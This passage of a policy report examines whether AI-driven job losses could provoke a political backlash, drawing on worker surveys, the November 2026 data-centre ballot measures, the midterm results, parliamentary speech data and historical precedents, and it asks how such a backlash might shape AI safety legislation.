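Young people seem the most worried about their own jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said young union members in Michigan feared spending years and going into debt to learn a trade that AI would then take over. The law professor Nathaniel Persily heard similar fears from skilled programmers at Stanford.

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) examined such fears in a larger survey, for which the polling organisation More in Common questioned 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. Workers aged 41 or under thought they were more likely to be replaced by AI than older workers thought they were. Danes were the least afraid of losing their jobs to AI. In India, 27% named automation by AI as the greatest threat to their careers, but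 the Indian sample came from an online panel in which 77% had degrees.

Jacobs wanted to know why welfare benefits have done so little to stop workers threatened by technology from turning to populists, as Gingrich found. One possibility is that a job provides more than pay. In the study's model, the income someone would need to give up a job willingly is:

*T* = *M* + (*N*ᵂ − *N*ᴼ) ÷ *α*

Here *M* is the salary, *N*ᵂ is the value of the purpose, companionship and status the job brings, *N*ᴼ is the value of the purpose, companionship and status the person would have out of work, and *α* is the value of an extra dollar. If someone loses a job that pays $60,000 a year and has other benefits worth $3,000 a year, a payment of $60,000 still leaves them $3,000 worse off.

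The survey asked people how much guaranteed income they would need to leave their jobs. About three-quarters of workers would leave for their current salary or less, but a fifth refused even 120% of it. Refusals were more common among people who valued the work itself (23%) than among those who worked mainly for pay and benefits (14%). So money could compensate most workers, but choosing to leave a job is different from being laid off, and people may have overestimated how happy they would be without work.

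The political results are weaker than the theory predicts. People who thought AI was likely to replace them were not detectably more likely to intend to vote for right-wing or populist parties. On questions asked only in Britain, they were also no more likely to call the system "rigged" or to want to tear down political institutions.

Jacobs's survey does not rule out a small effect. Its largest estimate was for people who valued their jobs for the status. If 25% of them supported such parties, the estimate implies that a large increase in perceived threat (one standard deviation) would raise this to about 27%, with a margin of error from roughly 24% to 30%. Most of the effects in the studies of imports and robots were about a percentage point or less, which the survey could easily have missed.

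People who expected AI to replace them took a more favourable view of its effects on politics than others did. Many were also optimistic about their industry. Among those who expected to be replaced, around half of those who valued their jobs for something other than pay thought AI would improve the availability of work in their field, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for pay.

People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were much more negative about its political effects, and the link was strongest among those who valued their jobs for more than money. In Britain, they were also more likely to think the system was rigged. Backlash may therefore depend less on whether people expect to lose their own jobs than on whether they expect to find another. But Jacobs stresses that the data cannot show cause and effect. People who are generally pessimistic might expect bad outcomes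 from both AI and politics.

### Experiments on automation and policy

Survey experiments can avoid this problem, because researchers decide at random who reads about job losses. In three experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines*, Zhang (2022) told American workers about the effects of automation. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

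In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) gave people different explanations for the same kind of layoffs. Demand for import barriers rose most when the explanation was foreign outsourcing, but it also rose when the explanation was new technology. This fits the 2016 election, when Trump won support in places with many robots by campaigning against trade and immigration.

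*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022), a Spanish study, found that workers who worried about new technology were no more likely than others to want compensation, but more likely to want policies that would slow its spread. AI companies that offer to share their profits may therefore be offering something worried workers did not ask for.

All three studies predate ChatGPT, and reading a paragraph about layoffs is a much weaker experience than watching colleagues lose their jobs. Zhang's experiments found no effect, which is good evidence that information alone changes little, but weaker evidence of how people would react to a real collapse.

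### How exposed places vote

Brookings' *The political geography of AI exposure*, by Muro, Jones and Methkupally, found that in the 2024 presidential election Democrats won 62 of the 100 counties most exposed to AI. Those 62 hold 75% of the hundred counties' population. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Brookings paper just accidentally explained Zohran Mamdani*, the researchers used records of how people use Claude and gave tasks that AI does alone twice the weight of tasks it only helps with. In Manhattan, between 14 and 19% of workers are in occupations where AI is already automating tasks.

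Earlier Brookings research found that congressional districts that voted Republican in 2018 were more exposed to older kinds of automation. If AI displaces workers where they are most exposed to it, the anger could instead begin among Democratic voters in large cities. Muro and colleagues warn that such urban counties may become "hotbeds" of agitated voters.

The researchers attribute the pattern on the map to where different occupations are located and make no claim about cause. Office work is concentrated in cities, and American cities voted Democratic long before ChatGPT, so the map does not show that AI has changed anyone's vote.

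Lichtenberg also links the map to New York's Democratic primaries in June 2026, when candidates backed by the city's socialist mayor, Zohran Mamdani, defeated several incumbents. The link is possible, but Lichtenberg offers no evidence that exposed workers voted differently from their neighbours. Mamdani had built his own campaign around rent and the cost of living, which would appeal to many of the same people.

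### The data-centre votes

The clearest political action against AI came from towns deciding whether to accept data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local contests that affected data centres, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| What voters did | Contests |
|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 |
| Approved partial bans, such as bans on large sites | 12 |
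| Approved six-month pauses | 3 |
| Approved other limits or statements of opposition | 7 |
| Rejected measures that favoured data centres | 13 |
| Rejected a review requirement for new developments | 1 |

The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected the review requirement. Voters had also chosen limits in all six local contests earlier in the year. Nine of the 41 measures in November were non-binding, but many of the others had immediate legal force. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term pauses could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity (Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*).

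These towns are not typical. A measure usually reaches the ballot because a developer has proposed a site or local opponents have organised, and 21 of the 41 contests were in Ohio. But opposition in Ohio went well beyond those towns. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres.

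Voters objected to data centres mainly for reasons other than jobs. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises utility bills and pollution, and Trapnell adds water use and noise. These are familiar objections to any large industrial site. A data centre also employs few people once it is running, so residents would live with these problems without gaining many jobs.

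Distrust of technology companies strengthened the opposition. In focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Mamo found that voters were angrier about a world that seemed to be changing too fast for them to control than about anything specific AI had done. Persily saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted on the measures.

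The votes therefore do not follow the claimed sequence of growth, then collapse, then backlash. People demanded and won restrictions on AI's infrastructure while unemployment was around 4%. Their grievance was partly economic, since the AI boom raises local electricity bills. But banning a data centre does not protect the jobs of the people who vote for the ban, because a town's office workers can still lose their jobs to software running in another state.

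### Did AI decide the midterms?

AI was also prominent in the campaigns for Congress. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and defeated him. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached.

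Commentators disagree about how much AI affected the 2026 midterms. Merchant counts AI among the election's biggest losers, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats to win. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) argues that voters endorsed limits on AI, though Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, has an interest in saying so. Hashim thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Hiscott and Hendrycks say its effect on the congressional results is unclear.

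The election results of rival campaign groups seem to support Merchant and Chow. Leading the Future, a network backed by technology investors and an OpenAI co-founder, launched with about $100 million in backing. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network lost the only competitive general-election race it entered, for a Senate seat in South Carolina, and that most of the Republicans the industry's groups supported also lost. Tomorrow Together, which backs candidates who favour regulating AI, won all six of its races.

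But Republicans lost almost everywhere. Democrats won the national vote by around 13 percentage points (Roberts 2026, *US mid-terms*), after a year in which prices rose faster than wages and the country fought an unpopular war. A Republican without AI industry money would have struggled too. Six wins out of six is also less impressive than it sounds, because if each candidate already had an 80% chance of winning, all six would win about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ = 0.26).

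Hashim's view fits the evidence best. With a lead of 13 points, Democrats would probably have won the House without mentioning AI, although the issue could have decided a few close seats. A better test would compare places that had voted similarly in the past, some with a disputed data centre and some without. It would still miss any effect of AI that was the same across the country.

### Hall's threshold

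Andrew Hall, the political scientist who wrote *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, thought that no backlash had begun by May 2026. He gave two reasons besides AI's low rank among issues. First, politicians were not proposing anything radical. The state bills he had collected from the previous three years contained modest measures on subjects such as child safety and worker monitoring, but nothing designed for mass displacement. Second, voters in both parties supported regulation in general but split along party lines when pollsters asked about specific economic policies.

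Hall's threshold for a real backlash is a two-point rise in unemployment that the public blames on AI. Such a rise would cost the president's party enough votes to have reversed the result of the 2024 presidential election. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of about 6% in 2030 if AI advances rapidly. That would be about two points above November's 4.0%, though AI might not cause the whole rise.

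Layoffs can also change the votes of people who keep their jobs. Hall cites the economist George Stigler, who observed in 1973 that elections swing by far more than the votes of the unemployed can explain.

The share of voters who know someone displaced by AI depends on where the job losses occur. If AI displaced 2% of workers at random and each voter knew 50 workers well, about 64% of voters would know at least one displaced person (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If the same losses all occurred in places with a tenth of the population, and people knew only their neighbours, a fifth of workers there would lose their jobs. Each voter there would know about ten of them, but the other 90% of the country would know none. Scattered losses could therefore worry a majority, while a local collapse would make a minority much angrier.

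Hall also thinks that voters who felt shut out of an AI boom might try to stop the boom itself, whereas in a recession the government can promise to bring growth back. He sees the Industrial Revolution as the closest precedent, when reaching a settlement took most of a century of protest and reform.

The midterm results are hard to reconcile with Hall's threshold. Voters approved 17 full or partial bans on data centres, the kind of concrete, punitive demand he counts as backlash, without any rise in unemployment that they could blame on AI. Hall had offered an explanation in May, citing the journalist Matthew Yglesias's argument that people oppose data centres more because they don't want them nearby than because of AI. Voters' motives in November mostly support this. The votes do show that AI can face serious restrictions before it displaces many workers, but they provide little evidence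 of how voters would react to mass layoffs.

Studies of earlier shocks suggest that Hall's threshold may also be too high, or may be based on the wrong measure. After the China shock, political differences appeared between places whose employment rates had diverged by less than one percentage point. The threshold might predict when a national backlash would occur, but a local one could start long before national unemployment rose.

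His second condition, a public story that blames AI, has more support. Danatbank's failure helped the Nazis more than Dresdner Bank's did, apparently because the public blamed Danatbank. In Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, people wanted import barriers even after reading that technology caused the layoffs. High unemployment might therefore produce a backlash against foreigners and have few consequences for AI.

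### Why Hall doubts the companies' offers

Hall argues that OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals for sharing AI's gains cannot prevent a backlash. In American history, people have usually won such bargains by organising and threatening something worse. The companies are also proposing terms for damage they expect to cause, so the public may treat the offer as an opening bid. By the time large layoffs began, voters would want more than the companies had offered, such as a worker veto over automation or a ban on AI in some sectors.

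German national health insurance is a partial exception. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced it in 1883, partly to weaken the socialists, and it lasted, so a government can create a durable benefit from above. But the socialist vote kept growing, which suggests that Hall is right to doubt whether such an offer would calm people.

Hall would rather have the companies publish data on who is losing work and commit to payments that start automatically when displacement passes a set level. He also wants researchers to prepare better policies before a crisis. These proposals are modest, but they do not depend on knowing how many jobs AI will eliminate. Automatic payments would work only if the companies could not back out once the payments became expensive.

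### Would displaced professionals be louder?

Bhaskar Chakravorti, who leads research for the Tufts index of AI job risk, expects displaced professionals to have more political influence than factory workers did. He told Fortune that they "know their congressman's phone number" and are good at writing, web design and marketing. In the Financial Times article *America’s coming revolt is in the ‘wired belt’*, he adds that writers and programmers are among the workers most at risk, and that seven swing states have a sixth of the country's vulnerable jobs.

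The argument about skills is plausible, since educated people vote and contact politicians more often. The argument about swing states is less persuasive, because those seven states have about 18% of the American population and a sixth of the vulnerable jobs, which is slightly less than their share. Job losses there could still decide a close election, but so could many other factors.

The workers who could protest most effectively may also have the least need to. Brookings (2026) estimated that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million most exposed American workers are in occupations whose members could generally cope well with losing a job. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative work, could not, because they are older or have little savings, narrow skills or few local alternatives. Women make up 86% of this group. A laid-off secretary in a small state capital, for example, does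 not fit Chakravorti's picture of a protester with a large professional network.

Organisation probably matters more than education. Hollywood's film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. They could write well, but they also had a union that could stop production, which most accountants and programmers lack. If employers shrink these occupations by hiring fewer graduates, there may never be mass layoffs that give workers a reason to organise.

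### Surplus elites

The sociologist Jack Goldstone, who studied revolutions in early modern Europe and Asia, offers a more alarming version of the argument. He measured the risk of political breakdown by multiplying three factors: hardship among ordinary people, competition among elites, and the weakness of the state's finances. Peter Turchin, who applied the theory to the United States, emphasises "elite overproduction", in which a society educates many more people for high positions than there are positions. Some of those who miss out then use their education and connections to lead movements against the existing order.

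AI could quickly increase the number of frustrated candidates. If 100 people compete for 90 positions, ten miss out. If AI removes a tenth of the positions, 81 remain and 19 people miss out, almost twice as many. Because Goldstone multiplies the three factors, this would be most dangerous in a country where ordinary people were also poorer and the government was short of money.

Turchin warned in 2010 that American instability was likely to peak around 2020, and his supporters cite that year's unrest and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Critics reply that the forecast was so broad that many events could have confirmed it. Historians also doubt that anyone can measure elite competition consistently across centuries. There is also a difference between a failed candidate for high office and an accountant who has to take a job in a shop.

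A surplus of graduates can also disappear. The economist Richard Freeman warned in *The Overeducated American* (1976) that the United States had too many graduates, but in the 1980s their pay rose strongly relative to other workers'. The theory reasonably explains why some unemployed professionals might lead a movement, but it is not precise enough to predict whether AI will create one or whether its leaders would reject democratic rules. Mamdani's allies in New York, whom Lichtenberg presents as the voice of anxious professionals, ran in primaries and won.

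### Violence

Violence over AI has been rare. In April 2026 someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and the shooter left a note opposing data centres. Later that month a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a suspect who, according to prosecutors, had written about the danger of AI causing human extinction. Crowds have also burned driverless taxis, most visibly in Los Angeles in June 2025, but those protests were over immigration raids.

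These acts used extremist methods, and the first two targeted people. They do not appear to have been responses to lost work, and there is no sign of a movement behind them like the one in Schleswig-Holstein. The Swing riots of 1830–32 were far larger, but most of the rioters could not vote, while opponents of data centres could vote and almost always won.

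## The policy record: what economic backlash could do to AI rules

In November 2026 angry voters changed the rules on where companies may build data centres. The last link of the chain concerns other rules, such as those that would help identify a dangerous AI system before its release. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends "radical optionality", which means that governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they would need to respond well later. By this standard, backlash does harm if it leaves governments less able to notice and respond to a serious danger, even if it produces many new laws about AI.

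### Four ways backlash could do harm

*Economic relief could crowd out laws on other AI risks*, because legislatures have limited time. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and accept outside audits. On 16 September, the House passed a bill on data centres' energy costs, which directs state regulators to consider making data centres pay for all the new power they need. This fits the crowding-out argument, but one week in Congress is weak evidence. The energy bill requires little of anyone, and disagreement over whether federal law should override state laws may also have delayed the others.

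The pressure for visible relief will probably grow. Janssen (2026) notes in *Dems Campaigned on Affordability. But Can They Deliver?* that the Democrats campaigned on affordability, and Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argue in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the party's AI policies must now affect how voters feel in their daily lives. Voters notice a lower electricity bill, but they don't notice a biological attack that never happens because a test stopped an AI model from helping someone build the weapon.

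However, backlash can also increase the total attention AI receives. Suppose a committee spends 5% of its hearings on AI, all of it on severe risks. If backlash raises AI's share to 20% and three-quarters of that goes to jobs and electricity bills, severe risks still get 5% of hearings.

*Blunt measures could replace targeted ones.* In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national ban on building data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and stop it from raising utility prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* argues that the bill does not define "safe" or "effective" and might push AI development into countries with weaker rules. The ban would also leave existing AI systems running, including any dangerous ones.

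*Weak or changing governments could fail to sustain rules.* Oversight of AI needs years of steady enforcement, and economic crises tend to split parliaments and weaken governments. Enforcement can drop sharply without any change in the law, much as approvals of trade adjustment aid did under the Reagan administration. The Democrats who won in 2026 had no common AI policy. Some wanted bans and worker protections, others preferred modest disclosure rules, and a third group had adopted the safety lobby's demands. "There is no plan," a party insider told Irwin and colleagues. An economic collapse would probably make these divisions, which arose without one, harder to resolve.

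*Democratic breakdown could remove oversight altogether.* Courts, journalists and opposition politicians can expose a company or agency that hides a dangerous failure. An authoritarian government might still test AI for its own protection, but nobody outside it could check the results or stop it from using AI against its citizens. McGuire points out in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI already makes it cheap for the American government to analyse location, purchase and browsing data it can buy without a warrant.

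A local collapse alone is unlikely to end democracy, since even in Germany the Nazis needed a national depression to win mass support. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes another way it could end. If AI and robots could supply a country's labour and military power, its elites would no longer depend on the population and could stop supporting public education and democracy. Carvalho calls this a tail risk. It would require much more capable machines than a local collapse would, and the people who gained from AI, rather than angry voters, would dismantle democracy.

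### What the measures of 2026 were for

The table sorts the main American measures by whether they address severe risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, large cyberattacks or a system that escapes its developer's control.

| Measure | Status | Main purpose | Addresses severe risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local limits on data centres | Voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 contests in November | Electricity costs, land use, local control | No, except by slowing construction |
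| New York's pause on large data centres | Began in July, for up to a year | Electricity costs, environment | No, except by slowing construction |
| Bill on data centres' energy costs | Passed the House in September | Making data centres pay for new power | No |
| Casar–Jacobs bill | Introduced in August | Taxes and worker protection | No |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez) | Proposed in March | Safety, jobs and prices | Partly, but leaves safety undefined |
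| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July | Audits, incident reports, risk assessments | Yes |
| "Kill switch" bill | Introduced in July | Power to shut down or restrict risky models | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October, under revision | Outside evaluation, court orders | Yes, but with weak powers |

The measures that took effect all concerned data centres, and most of their supporters had aims other than preventing a catastrophe. New York's one-year construction ban applies to sites above 50 megawatts without permits, according to The Real Deal's *Hochul orders 1-year ban on large data center construction* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul said the pause would give the state time to write rules, which her press release, WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, says are meant to protect the environment and electricity customers. *Data Centers Were on the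 Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports anger in Texas over a tax break for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion. An organiser there said rural people resented the tax break because officials had told them there was no money for schools.

Neither of the federal safety bills was a response to layoffs. The FRONTIER Act would place the heaviest duties on the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The "kill switch" bill followed a cyber incident involving OpenAI (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Economic anger and safety legislation were therefore developing mostly separately in 2026, so it is hard to say whether one was helping or harming the other.

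Anthropic's draft AI safety bill shows that safety rules can be weak for reasons unrelated to economic backlash. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The bill would not cover the loss of 19,000 jobs that each pay $60,000, which would cost the imaginary commuting zone about $1.1 billion a year in wages. This limit is sensible for a safety law, but it would give displaced workers little reason to campaign for one.

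In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticizes the bill's powers, explaining that evaluators could certify themselves and so might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider the harm from blocking the model but not the harm from allowing it. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress. That would be a particular weakness if an economic crisis left Congress deadlocked.

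The draft also had stronger provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft turned the company's existing proposals into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He promised to revise the section that would override state laws. Hashim attributes the draft's caution to Anthropic's fear of a capricious government that had already targeted the company. Any harm from backlash should therefore be measured against the rules Congress would otherwise have passed, which might also have been weak.

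### The case that backlash helps

Rules against disasters that have not happened rarely have a mass following, so their supporters often need votes from people with other concerns. In July 2025, while the Senate was considering a moratorium on state AI laws, Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to a compromise with its main sponsor and then abandoned it, and the moratorium failed within a day (Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*). Blackburn was mainly concerned about children and musicians, not catastrophes, but the moratorium's defeat left California free to pass SB 53, a safety law for advanced AI, later that year.

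Anger over jobs and electricity bills could add many more votes for AI rules. It already crosses party lines, uniting Sanders and the right-wing populist Steve Bannon (Janssen 2026, *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*). The day after the 2026 midterms, Hashim predicted that Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. With large majorities, Democrats would need to compromise less, and the defeats of industry-backed candidates would make members less afraid of the industry's campaign money.

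The president's veto is the main obstacle. If Democrats held 56 Senate seats, as Hashim thought possible, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and, if they held 261 House seats, 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks President Trump might sign a bill after such a heavy defeat, especially if AI companies opposed it less. That is possible, but the defeat alone would not make it likely.

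Safety advocates might also lose control of the alliance. Transformer describes them as a "very junior partner" to environmental and labour groups, which have more members and bigger lobbies. When presenting the data-centre bill, Sanders spoke at length about AI as a threat to human survival, while Ocasio-Cortez focused on other harms. A deal could easily keep the worker protections and drop the testing. Transformer still concludes that populism may be the only way to get catastrophic risks onto the agenda, because purely technical proposals have little support.

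Backlash might also help by slowing AI down. Suppose companies planned to increase their computing capacity steadily from 100 to 200 units over two years. If building bans stopped 45% of that growth, the share Goldman Sachs thought short-term pauses might affect, capacity would reach only 155 units. The original plan would have reached that level after about 13 months, so the bans would delay companies by almost 11 months. If developers moved half of the blocked projects elsewhere, the delay would be about five months. Better software could shorten it further by getting more out of existing computers.

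A delay helps safety only if somebody uses the time to work on safety. New York is using its one-year delay to write rules for data centres, which will not help anyone test a dangerous model. A federal agency would gain much more from the same year if it hired experts and learned to evaluate models.

McGuire argues that the United States should prepare a better AI policy before the anger peaks. AI capabilities have been doubling about every four months, McGuire notes, so the best models could be 250 times more capable by the 2028 presidential election. (Eight doublings in 32 months would give a factor of 256.) McGuire expects the resulting disruption to make AI the most important issue in that election and considers both near-zero regulation and a "draconian pause" politically unsustainable. McGuire instead wants the government to test advanced models before release, limit AI surveillance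 of citizens, share the economic gains widely and protect the American lead over China.

The case for preparing early is stronger than the forecast of a backlash. A model that is 250 times more capable on some measure will not necessarily displace 250 times as many workers, because firms take time to adopt it, and AI was the deciding issue for very few voters in 2026. But preparing early would be worthwhile even if the backlash came in 2032. Trump's tariffs won votes without bringing back factory jobs, so politicians facing an angry public may have little reason to wait for a measure that works.

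### Governments that need the growth

Both of these arguments depend on governments acting on public anger. A third view is that governments will protect the AI industry whatever voters want, because they depend on the growth it promises. Carvalho argues that rich countries have made welfare commitments they can no longer afford and are desperate for new technology to pay for them. Competition with other countries adds to the pressure. Governments may therefore give AI companies separate, more lenient laws.

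There is some support for this in American policy. According to McGuire, the national AI framework that the White House released in March 2026 concentrated on overriding state regulations, with limited federal measures for child safety. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, observes that companies called themselves "pro-regulation" in 2023, but that the political resistance to holding them accountable has since become stronger than ever. Industry donations may also divide the Democrats who want regulation, as Janssen (2026) suggests in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*

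It is less clear how much the economy depends on AI. McGuire calls AI the driving force behind the American economy, but Furman estimated that the AI boom had raised GDP by only about 0.6%. Politicians may respond more to share prices than to GDP, and share prices fell sharply after the midterms.

The protection seems weaker at the local level. Hochul ordered New York's pause in July, and business groups warned that it could hurt the state (Hughes and Chayes 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for pauses. This is likely because a town near a data centre bears the noise and higher bills but receives little of the national growth, whereas voters judge a president partly on the whole economy.

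If a national government shielded the AI industry until a region's economy collapsed, the reaction might be harsher. Voters who had asked for modest rules and got none would be more likely to support a ban.

### What 33 parliaments said about AI and work

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how politicians respond to AI. It draws on 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for words related to AI and automation found 19,411 possible matches. An AI model then identified 5,317 speeches that discussed AI and work, and recorded whether each presented AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response it proposed. The model's judgments of which speeches were relevant matched a human coder's for 98% of the 538 speeches checked.

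Politicians mostly wanted to promote AI. The figures below are shares of all the responses they proposed, and one speech could contain two.

| Response | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion and investment | 55.2% | Infrastructure, help for firms adopting AI |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Safeguards, worker voice, bans, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling, AI education |
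| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter hours |

Chueri and Törnberg found that parties were already arguing about whether to speed AI up or restrain it before anyone knew who the losers would be. Researchers had generally expected technology to displace workers first and politicians to argue about compensation afterwards. Legislators' willingness to discuss a harm that had not yet happened is encouraging for McGuire's plan to act early, but most of them used the opportunity to call for faster adoption. The largest part of regulation, 36%, concerned copyright and the creative industries rather than lost jobs.

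The radical left was the clearest supporter of restriction, and its speakers called AI a threat to work in about nine in ten of the speeches where they took a clear view. The radical right sounded much like mainstream conservatives and favoured adoption. Workers exposed to automation have tended to move towards the radical right. If displaced workers brought such a party to power, it might promote AI and blame immigrants for the lost jobs. Backlash could then weaken AI rules without leading to any building bans.

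Parties in government were more favourable to AI than opposition parties, even after controls for ideology, country and year. This fits the view that governments need the growth but does not prove it, because taking office may not have caused the difference. Promotion of AI also included building the state's own technical capacity, which careful governance needs.

The study provides a rough test of whether debate about AI and work crowds out debate about other AI issues. Speeches that matched the AI search grew from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of these that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches on AI and work therefore tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.19% to 0.57%, but the other matches also grew, from about 0.87% to 1.13%. The study does not show how many of these other speeches concerned severe risks.

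Chueri and Törnberg acknowledge that their evidence comes from speeches, not laws, and these speeches came before AI had displaced many workers. Visible layoffs could make compensation much more popular or lead the radical right to change its position.

### Good and bad laws after past crises

Some crises have produced both poor remedies and lasting reforms. During the Depression, the United States adopted the Smoot–Hawley Tariff in 1930 and federal deposit insurance in 1933. In Europe, Carvalho notes, the upheaval of industrialisation and the threat of socialist revolution led governments to create pensions, unemployment insurance and public health care. Those reforms took generations to put in place.

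American drug regulation is a closer parallel, because it began with an economic grievance and ended with a safety law. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the high price of medicines. His bill had lost much of its force by the summer of 1962, when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Within months Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked and to wait for government approval before selling it. The law left out Kefauver's main proposals on prices.

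These cases suggest that legislators in a crisis often pass whatever they have already prepared, as Congress did with higher tariffs and deposit insurance. In late 2026 American legislators had both kinds of AI proposal ready, from building bans to the FRONTIER Act. The thalidomide case also suggests that a safety law may need a safety scandal to pass. Widespread layoffs would more naturally lead to relief for workers, but a serious AI accident during a period of economic anger could win votes for mandatory testing. However, people remember lasting reforms better than failed bills, so a few well-known successes are weak evidence of how often crises lead to good laws.

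No observed case includes every step from local economic collapse during national growth to a backlash that weakens the governance of a dangerous technology. The Swing riots may come closest, since they broke out while the national economy was growing and may have held back new technology. But threshing machines posed no danger comparable to a biological weapon, so there was no careful governance for the riots to damage. The American measures of 2026 did concern AI, but they came before any region had lost its main industry to it. In 2027 the new Congress will have to choose between relief, restrictions and safety rules. If unemployment stays near 4%, those choices will be better evidence of how politicians respond to anger over electricity bills than of how they would respond to mass displacement.
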